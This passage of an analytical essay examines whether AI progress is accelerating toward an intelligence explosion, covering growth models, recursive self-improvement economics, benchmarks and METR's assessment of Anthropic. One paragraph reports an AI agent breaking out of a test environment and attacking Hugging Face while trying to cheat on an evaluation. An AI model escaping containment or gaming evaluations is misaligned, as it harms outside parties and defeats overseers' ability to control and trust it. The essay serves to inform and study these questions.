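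Dates and scores in the table below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, apart from the March figure.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | Under 1% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Part of the rise in September came from the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The score of 99.9% came from a setup that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. Even 62.7% is a very large increase in six months. With its hidden reasoning preserved, the model used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

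The foundation had measured that human standard before the launch, and it stayed fixed. Exponential progress didn't prevent AI from reaching it. But a person could have applied Kelly's argument throughout, correctly saying in March that the hard part lay ahead and in November that a hard part still did, since ARC Prize was already looking for tests of open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. That wouldn't have shown whether AI had passed the human standard in between.

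The foundation wants to measure the gap between current AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it calls "definitionally a moving target". The gap is somewhat like a mirage because it moves as AI improves. But the foundation has a fixed definition of AGI, which is the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. If that definition doesn't change, the foundation should one day be unable to design another test that people pass and AI fails. AI is also mastering the tests more quickly. By the foundation's account, the first test lasted from 2019 to 2024, while AI scores on the third rose from almost nothing to nearly 100% in about half a year.

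The scores are weaker evidence about whether ability rose suddenly or steadily. ARC Prize called the September result a "step-function change", but a test score can only range from 0 to 100% and can rise sharply while the ability behind it grows steadily. ARC Prize also observed a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game's rules usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. If many of the games need roughly the same level of understanding, a model slightly above that level will solve most of them and one slightly below will solve few. So the scores show that AI passed a threshold, and when, but not that its underlying ability jumped.

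### Getting used to it

People might also fail to notice a jump because each new ability quickly comes to seem ordinary. This psychological claim could be true even if the mathematical argument failed. Altman wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes," and described how people go from amazement that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel.

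Kelly's essay contains an older form of the same idea. He retold a friend's joke about cavemen around a campfire, one of whom realizes that they are all talking. The others have no idea what he means. The writer and investor Esther Dyson compared it to waking up, since a dreamer doesn't know that waking is possible. Kelly thought that people can't perceive such a transition while they are inside it, only in retrospect. Altman, by contrast, thought that the past looks flat in retrospect. What people see when they look back may depend on whether they still remember their old standards.

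According to the mathematical argument, the curve has no jump to notice, whereas on the psychological account there might be a very large one that people would overlook. The second idea is a reason for worry, so anyone who finds comfort in the first should be careful not to confuse the two.

Writing down a prediction in advance makes it harder to redefine what counts as impressive. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize guessed that AI would keep needing more moves than people, even in games it could solve. In September it reported that the guess was wrong for the best models. Kurzweil complained in 2005 that skeptics treat each remaining weakness of AI as a permanent "bastion" of human superiority. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its plan for harder tests is consistent with its earlier position, though it might look like the kind of retreat Kurzweil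 complained about.

Disagreements about the singularity usually lack any such terms. Altman's remark in July 2026 came soon after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. The analyst Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity, because the AI had not set its own goals and could not sustain itself, and OpenAI could still shut it down. Jackson at least named conditions that someone could check. Without such conditions, people could treat every new capability as the singularity or as just another product.

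Passing a threshold may also change less than people expect. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects no discontinuity even if AI can do every well-defined task in most office jobs, because nobody knows how to specify the work between those tasks, so people will still do it. If he is right, people who notice no jump haven't missed one.

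People may therefore feel no jump because takeoff hasn't started, because it is under way at a steady doubling rate, because they have grown used to it, or because bottlenecks are holding back its effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people would notice no jump if no takeoff were under way, and 70% would notice none if one were. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a takeoff was under way should lower that to about 18% after noticing no jump. It would be just as wrong to treat an uneventful year as a sign of takeoff on the grounds that real transitions are imperceptible, since uneventful years are even more common without a takeoff.

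Noticing a jump isn't strong evidence either. With the same numbers, it would raise the estimate from 20% to about 27%. Kelly opened his 2006 essay by remarking on a "visceral sense" that computers and the web were bringing about something like a singularity, at a time when the leading AI systems could not hold a conversation.

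## When growth is faster than exponential

Kelly's argument that the jump always recedes fails if doubling times shrink. In that case, a thousandfold rise that is two years away now may be only six months away in eighteen months.

### A formula with an end date

A common model of this kind of growth is

dA/dt = k × A<sup>1+b</sup>

Here A is AI capability, k sets the overall pace, and b measures how strongly capability feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k × A<sup>b</sup>. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, the growth rate rises with A, and each doubling takes 1/2<sup>b</sup> times as long as the one before.

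The equation can be solved in three steps, with A<sub>0</sub> as the capability at the start:

1. Separate the variables: A<sup>−(1+b)</sup> dA = k dt
2. Integrate from the start to time t: A<sub>0</sub><sup>−b</sup> − A<sup>−b</sup> = b × k × t
3. Solve for A: A(t) = A<sub>0</sub> / (1 − b × k × A<sub>0</sub><sup>b</sup> × t)<sup>1/b</sup>

The bracket in step 3 starts at 1 and shrinks over time. It reaches zero at t = 1/(b × k × A<sub>0</sub><sup>b</sup>), and A passes every finite value before then. Any b above zero gives such a date, but the date is far in the future if b is small. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

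| b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Date at which the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | Never |
| 0.1 | 7% shorter | After 15 years |
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | After 41 months |
| 1 | Half | After 24 months |
| 2 | A quarter | After 16 months |

When b is 1, growth is hyperbolic, as described earlier, but the first doubling takes 12 months instead of four years. The next doublings take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the whole series fits within 24 months. If A starts at 1, the formula simplifies to A = 24/(24 − t), with t in months. A thousandfold rise from the current level is about 24 months away at the start, 12 months away after the first year and 6 months away at month 18. On an exponential curve with the same first doubling, it would still be ten years away at each of those dates.

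A version of Kelly's mirage occurs even when growth is faster than exponential. If b is 1, the end date is always two current doubling times away, even though it keeps getting closer in calendar time. When a doubling takes 12 months, 24 months remain, and when it takes 3 months, 6 remain.

No real system could follow the formula to its end date. The tenth doubling would take 17 hours and the twentieth about a minute, which is too short to train anything. In the Forethought paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The claim is only that the formula might fit for a while, and that capability might rise a long way in that time.

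### How late the curves separate

The table below compares the case where b is 1 with steady doubling every 12 months.

| Month | Doubling times halve | Doubling times stay at 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 21 | 8 | 3.36 |

The accelerating system stays slightly behind the other throughout the first year and draws level at month 12. An analyst who took one reading a year could not tell them apart at that point, even though the accelerating system's formula breaks down twelve months later and the other system can continue indefinitely.

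Measurement error makes it take even longer to tell the two curves apart. If each reading might be 10% too high or too low, the ranges for the curves overlap until about month 16. If readings might be off by 20%, the ranges overlap until month 18 or 19, when less than six months remain. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they assume the analyst already knows that growth must follow one of these two curves.

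Error can also produce a false alarm. Suppose growth is steady, but the reading at month 6 is 6% too low. The readings for the first year are then 1, 1.33 and 2, the same as if each doubling took half as long as the last. The analyst would report that growth had risen from 33% to 50% per half-year and might predict an explosion within twelve months.

Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess, where AI has improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings. Elo is based on the logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same progress is exponential when expressed as odds. Switching to a logarithm can make acceleration disappear from a graph, but it can't remove a true end date, because if a quantity grows without limit as that date approaches, so does its logarithm.

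Other changes of scale can remove the infinity. If an AI system makes mistakes less and less often, the average time between mistakes might reach infinity on a particular date. Measured by reliability, the system would have reached 100% on one kind of task. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI system can complete, is somewhat like this, so even an infinite time horizon wouldn't show that the system was as intelligent as a person.

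### Acceleration without an end date

Growth can also accelerate forever without an end date. Suppose the *n*th doubling takes 12/*n* months, so the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. The total time in months is 12 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …), and this sum grows past any limit, though very slowly. Only a finite number of doublings therefore fit before any given date.

The first two doublings take as long as they did when b was 1, so both systems are at 4 at month 18. The third takes 3 months in one case and 4 in the other. An analyst would need to measure that difference precisely to learn whether the curve has an end date, and even then the pattern might change later. Ord points out that, in general, whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future relationship between capability and its rate of increase. Measurements over a limited range can provide evidence about that relationship,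 but they can't settle whether growth reaches infinity.

Growth can still be fast even if it never becomes infinite at a finite date. In this example, the system completes 10 doublings within three years, 30 within four (about a billionfold increase) and 82 within five.

Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would never reach infinity, so the growth is not hyperbolic, though readers of the economic literature might think it is. The measure would still rise about 310-fold in the first year. Someone who asks whether AI progress "has gone hyperbolic" may therefore be reassured by a "no" even when progress is alarmingly fast.

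Equations like the one above produce this kind of growth only in a narrow range of cases. The rate of increase has to grow faster than A, but only by a factor as weak as the logarithm of A. If the rate instead grows as A raised to any fixed power above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord argues that the range becomes much wider once the model includes the time an improvement takes to feed back into research.

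### The time around the loop

The equation assumes that every improvement starts to help immediately. In practice, a better training method speeds up research only after a company has trained, tested and deployed a model that uses it. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. Feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker also has a generation time. If they are 30 meters apart, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone.

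Suppose AI capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If the growth is continuous, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If each generation instead takes a year to build and adds A² to the capability of the one before, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five. A still grows astonishingly fast, but it is finite at every date, because only finitely many generations fit into a finite time and each adds a finite amount.

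Ord proves that growth has an end date only if the gains add up to infinity and the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, say one day, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it has no end date, however much each generation gains.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If each pass through a loop takes a year, and successive passes multiply capability by 2, then 4, then 16, the doubling time shrinks rapidly while the generation time stays at one year.

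In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how AI researchers could speed up their own work by improving the computers they run on. Each time they doubled the computers' speed, they would halve the time they needed for the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, they would reach infinite speed after four. Real factories can't make new chips that quickly, and Ord considers it highly unlikely that people or AI systems could push generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The loops in AI research run at very different speeds. A successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades to design, a better way to train a model takes months, and an AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements.

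He therefore thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. It accelerates as AI takes over the work and generation times fall, then becomes exponential again at machine speed, and finally levels off. During the machine-speed phase, Kelly's observation that an exponential curve looks the same from every point would hold again, with a far shorter doubling time. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would show how much of the acceleration was still to come.

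Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares how much an improvement raises research productivity through the loop with how quickly further progress gets harder. As in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, the threshold is 1, and above it the effects of an extra improvement grow with each development cycle. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effects can at most double every six months, even if the company hires thousands of people. In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff and computing power make progress faster without changing the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of self-amplification, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

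The reproduction number can also be above 1 for an industry when it is below 1 for every company in it. Suppose there are two companies, and an improvement at either one leads to a further improvement 70% as large at the same company and another 40% as large at its rival. Neither company's loop would sustain itself alone, but across both companies the further improvements add up to 110% of the original. Hanson's position in the dispute over locality allowed for this kind of collective acceleration.

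### What determines b

Several recent models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

A is now the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labor, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as many ideas, because they get in one another's way. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

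With a fixed number of human researchers, L stays constant, and any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. But if AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, the exponents combine to 1 + λ − β, and therefore

b = λ − β

An explosion happens only if λ is larger than β, so that the extra researchers more than make up for each new idea being harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the two values are swapped, each takes 15% more time. Estimates of both exponents are rough, so reasonable people can disagree about the sign of b from the same data.

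Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β from history. If progress has been steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take efficiency and research effort to have each roughly tripled every year. That makes the ratio about 1 and b about zero for fully automated research, which is on the border. But they also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. If research effort still tripled, the ratio would be about 2.1 and b would be clearly positive.

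Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research, which makes faster-than-exponential growth seem less likely. AI might be different because the field is young, but historical studies of software don't show that past progress is enough to sustain further progress without help from AI researchers.

A shortage of computing power could also slow the loop, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. The paper cites an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

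Algorithms have improved while computing power grew rapidly, and much of the gain seems to apply mainly to large training runs. If this limit is inherent to algorithms, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon run out of useful discoveries. But it might only reflect what people chose to work on, since companies that expected more chips every year had little reason to look for methods suited to fewer.

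AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that stage free, the total cost only halves, so efficiency doubles. While that stage is improving quickly, overall progress can look like the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary speedup a "growth spurt".

More chips would relieve some of these limits, and better AI brings in money to buy them. But that economic loop is slower because people have to build the factories and data centers. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

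### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues call growth "self-sustaining" if it would keep accelerating without any increase in staff or computing, which is the case when b is above zero. They estimate how close AI is to this point using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale based on many benchmarks. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index.

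With λ/β at about 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles just to keep the growth rate constant. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make researchers about twice as productive, a gain of about 15% per point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers, but by April 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% per point.

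At 9%, a doubling of efficiency increases research effort by only about half, so the loop has roughly 56% of the required strength. By this estimate b is negative, so with staff and computing held constant, each doubling would take longer than the one before.

A loop this strong would still raise the eventual total to about 2.3 times the original gain, because each improvement leads to further improvements 56% as large. At 90% strength, the total would be ten times the original gain. Progress could therefore become very fast before the loop was strong enough to sustain itself. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speedup, with no explosion, would bring a decade of human-speed progress every year.

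### Naam's case against an explosion

The technology writer Ramez Naam gives a much lower estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He argues that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, "let alone run away". That puts it at 10% to 20% of the required strength, where it would add only 11% to 25% to the original gains. Naam, who usually leans toward optimism about technology and expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, claims that even fully autonomous self-improvement need not be explosive.

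His chart of the loop's strength links to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues as its model, so the disagreement is more about the numbers than the theory. In their model, a loop five to ten times too weak corresponds to a total uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6 over the same 16 points, instead of 4. This is quite plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported between 1.4 and 2.

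Naam also argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research, that impressive results come with sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. A follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), compared forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in AI 2027, an influential scenario of rapid takeoff, was more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

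We can infer little about the strength of the feedback loop from how large these gaps are, because the loop's strength depends on how much research speeds up when AI improves. If benchmarks always overstated task length 33-fold, real task length would still double whenever the benchmark figure did. The trends matter more. According to Naam, the gap is widening, and OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If this continues, each further point on a benchmark index will help researchers less than the last, and the loop will weaken.

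The best reply is that his estimate assumes the loop will stay about as strong as it has been. Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger, and an average over 16 points would hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold uplift had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency really improves tenfold a year while research effort triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below his 9% estimate.

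Even so, the reply doesn't show that an explosion is under way. It combines a probably inflated uplift with the highest estimate of efficiency growth, and research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that the company finds AI researchers very useful, but also that returns are diminishing steeply if progress did not speed up to match.

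In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration a loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. Naam writes that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The data fit his conclusion that the loop is currently too weak better than the opposite conclusion, but they don't support a figure as precise as "5–10×".

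The loop's strength could also change abruptly if developers removed a major weakness. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees with skeptics that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, but he expects superintelligence by 2030. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, instead expects a year or more of rapid progress without a fast takeoff. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's article on his blog, says in its preface that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" with or without an explosion. By November, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) increasingly doubted that the explosion was the right thing to argue about.

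### Ceilings and S-curves

Theodore Modis, who criticized Kurzweil's chart, also has an objection that applies to all accelerating growth. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that natural growth never stays exponential and always turns out to follow an S-curve. In the simplest version, called logistic growth, the growth rate falls as the process uses up its room to grow. A rabbit population in a fenced field grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off when the field can feed no more.

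Modis also estimates how much growth is left. By the time an exponential curve is 15% above the matching S-curve, the process has reached 13% of its ceiling, so the ceiling is less than eight times the current level. He argues that growth can't seriously affect society until it has reached about a tenth of its final size, just as a seedling below a tenth of the tree's height can still be eaten by rabbits. He concludes from American oil production, computer chips and world population that at most a 14-fold increase remains once people feel the effects, which he considers too little to be alarming.

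The general claim is surely right, since no physical quantity can grow forever, but the case for a 14-fold limit is much weaker. AI's effects on society depend on how its abilities compare with people's, and people's abilities are not a fixed fraction of AI's eventual ceiling. The limit also fits recent experience poorly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a 14-fold increase takes little more than two years.

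A high ceiling would barely slow an explosion on the way up. If b is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, capability reaches 500 times its starting level just before month 24. If growth slows logistically toward a ceiling of 1,000 times the starting level, capability reaches 500 times about five days later.

If the ceiling is only 14 times the starting level, growth levels off before it amounts to much. The size of the rise therefore depends on the height of the ceiling, and the early part of the curve gives very little information about that. At a tenth of its ceiling, a logistic curve is only about 10% below the exponential, well within the error of most measures of AI. A commenter under Felten's post for CITP thought it nearly impossible to predict where such a curve will bend until one has almost reached the bend.

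Kurzweil accepted that individual technologies follow S-curves but expected new ones to keep replacing them, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Modis replied that the whole sequence forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Burtsev's model allows for both outcomes. Progress within one approach to AI gets harder until the reproduction number falls below 1, but a major scientific advance can raise that number again. A takeoff might therefore come in several bursts separated by pauses, and during a pause nobody could be sure whether the growth had ended.

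## Measuring acceleration while it is under way

Applying any of these models to the present requires knowing how fast AI is improving and whether the pace is still rising. In 2026 neither is easy to establish, even for people at the leading companies. Tests become too easy to measure further progress, researchers misjudge how much AI helps them, different causes can produce the same change in the trend, and companies keep much of the best evidence private.

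### Tests that run out of hard questions

METR gives people and AI models the same tasks and rates each task by how long it takes the people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so Cotra (2026) judged her guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

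She didn't treat the 12-hour figure as exact, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress even at one doubling every four months. The interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated, rather than measured, how long they would take a person. If a test has ten tasks longer than a working day and a model solves seven, luck on two of them could move its success rate to 50% or 90%.

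Indexes that combine many questions have the same weakness. In one of the indexes in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Let a be 1. If a model's ability rises from exactly the question's difficulty to 2 points above it, its chance of a correct answer goes from 50% to 88%. If its ability rises by the same amount from 4 points above to 6, the chance goes from 98.2% to 99.8%. On a hundred such questions, the model gets 38 more right in the first case and one or two more in the second. Progress can therefore speed up while the scores level off.

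The obvious remedy is to write harder questions. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. It concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

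Long tasks are slow to calibrate. To time a task that takes a person three months, METR would have to wait three months, and if the best model's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by about 70% in the meantime. Open-ended tasks need people to judge the results. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

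These results suggest that AI's judgment lags well behind its coding. But the test can't distinguish between levels of ability that all score zero, just as it couldn't if they all scored 100%. If none of the designs is useful, the models could be one year or ten years from producing a useful one.

### How people misjudge their own speedup

A company could instead ask its researchers how much faster they work with AI, but a trial METR ran in early 2025 gives reason to distrust their answers. METR randomly chose the tasks on which open-source developers could use AI. The developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, when it had slowed them down by about 20%. AI models are far better now and developers have had more practice with them, so the slowdown is out of date. The misjudgment is still worrying, because people who did the work every day got even the direction of the effect wrong.

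METR (2026) said in its February progress report that the experiment has since become harder to run. Developers choose which tasks they submit, and many now run several AI agents at once, so it is unclear how long any one task took. If developers hold back the tasks they least want to do without AI, the trial probably understates how much AI helps.

Staff surveys have other problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which used an employee survey as evidence that AI was not close to automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from the models in question was very low.

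Counting output avoids the problem of self-assessment but raises the question of what the output is worth. Anthropic reported that its staff were contributing eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. A simple economic model gives an idea of the size of the overstatement. Let a researcher's output R depend equally on code, C, and on everything else the researcher does, N, such as reading, planning and talking to colleagues:

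R = C<sup>½</sup> × N<sup>½</sup>

If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, R rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. But AI-written code also tends to be longer. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task. If extra length accounts for a factor of 1.8, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and R rises by a factor of only 2.1. Some of the remaining code may be work nobody would have bothered to do by hand. However, the model also assumes that AI gives no help with N, which is too pessimistic.

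"Fourfold uplift" can also mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a strict version, called serial labor acceleration. A company has a fourfold acceleration if it would be equally happy with AI or with every technical employee working four times as fast without it, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. An employee answering a survey may mean something much weaker. A programmer who finishes a job in one hour instead of four can truthfully report a fourfold speedup, but if such jobs used to fill a tenth of the week, the week's work goes only 8% faster. The article says it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models were giving its staff a fourfold acceleration in the strict sense.

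### Other causes of a faster trend

Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't show why the pace had changed. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four capability measures, using data up to April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and tested how well each curve predicted results from the months after the data it was fitted to.

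Progress had sped up on three of the measures. Across all three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not yet determine a precise growth rate.

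The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies have not trained them much for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error on a huge scale.

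On this evidence, a new training method can double or triple the pace of progress once, even if AI systems do none of the research. If nothing else changes, progress then continues along a steeper straight line. When a company uses more computing power to train an unusually large model, its scores may also jump ahead of the trend, then level off until the trend catches up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the large gain that came with Claude Mythos Preview, raises this possibility. Outsiders couldn't rule it out because reliable figures for the computing power used to train that model weren't public.

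These causes also overlap with self-improvement. AI agents might have helped find the better training method or make a larger training run work. An outsider could correctly identify the method as the cause and still be wrong about whether people or machines were responsible for it.

### Evidence that stays inside the company

Companies use their newest models for months before releasing them, and they never release some of them. People outside the companies can therefore learn of an acceleration late or miss it entirely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Adding the latest of these raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old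 pace.

METR has had the best opportunity so far to see such evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, as well as data on training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR's access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models had limits.

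METR published its assessment on 5 November. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that removals had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible but awkward, because the details that would best show how AI speeds up research are presumably also the ones a competitor would most like to copy.

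### METR's estimate

The central public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
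| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty of one analysis. The wider range shows how much the answer changes with the analyst's choices, such as which models to include. The last row is a judgment that also draws on evidence the public can't see. Mowshowitz presents 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, which makes it sound more like a calculation than it was. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR's staff did not entirely agree among themselves.

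Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making in one year what would previously have taken nearly two. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would necessarily make 1.9 too high.

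METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year. According to Chan and Huamani, METR understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that it soon might.

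Readers can examine the estimate of the pace, at least roughly, because METR published a chart of the index, but they can't examine the 80% because METR's reasons for it are among the parts Anthropic removed. METR says that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organizations, even with full access, remained very unsure how to combine it.

### Other readings of the same chart

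dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's chart under different assumptions. A one-time jump with the arrival of Mythos, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the points quite well. Research should take some time to benefit from a new model, and with a ten-week delay after an early version of Mythos the new slope was 1.69 times the old one. dprkay's tentative conclusion was that the acceleration had been about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and had reached twofold only recently. If so, the current pace is about what METR estimated, but the trend is more worrying, since a line that keeps getting steeper is what a compounding rise would produce.

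People at Anthropic gave other explanations too. METR quoted eleven of the company's researchers. By dprkay's count, two of them credited hiring, one as the main cause and the other as one of the top two. A third favored a non-AI cause that Anthropic removed from the text.

A more fundamental objection comes from a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that a pseudonymous writer opened in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore had one doubling, at a different time, and the pace of the industry's best models has not quadrupled. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because agents were not good enough in 2024. Anthropic's doubling may have come from the same improvement in training,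 a year or so later.

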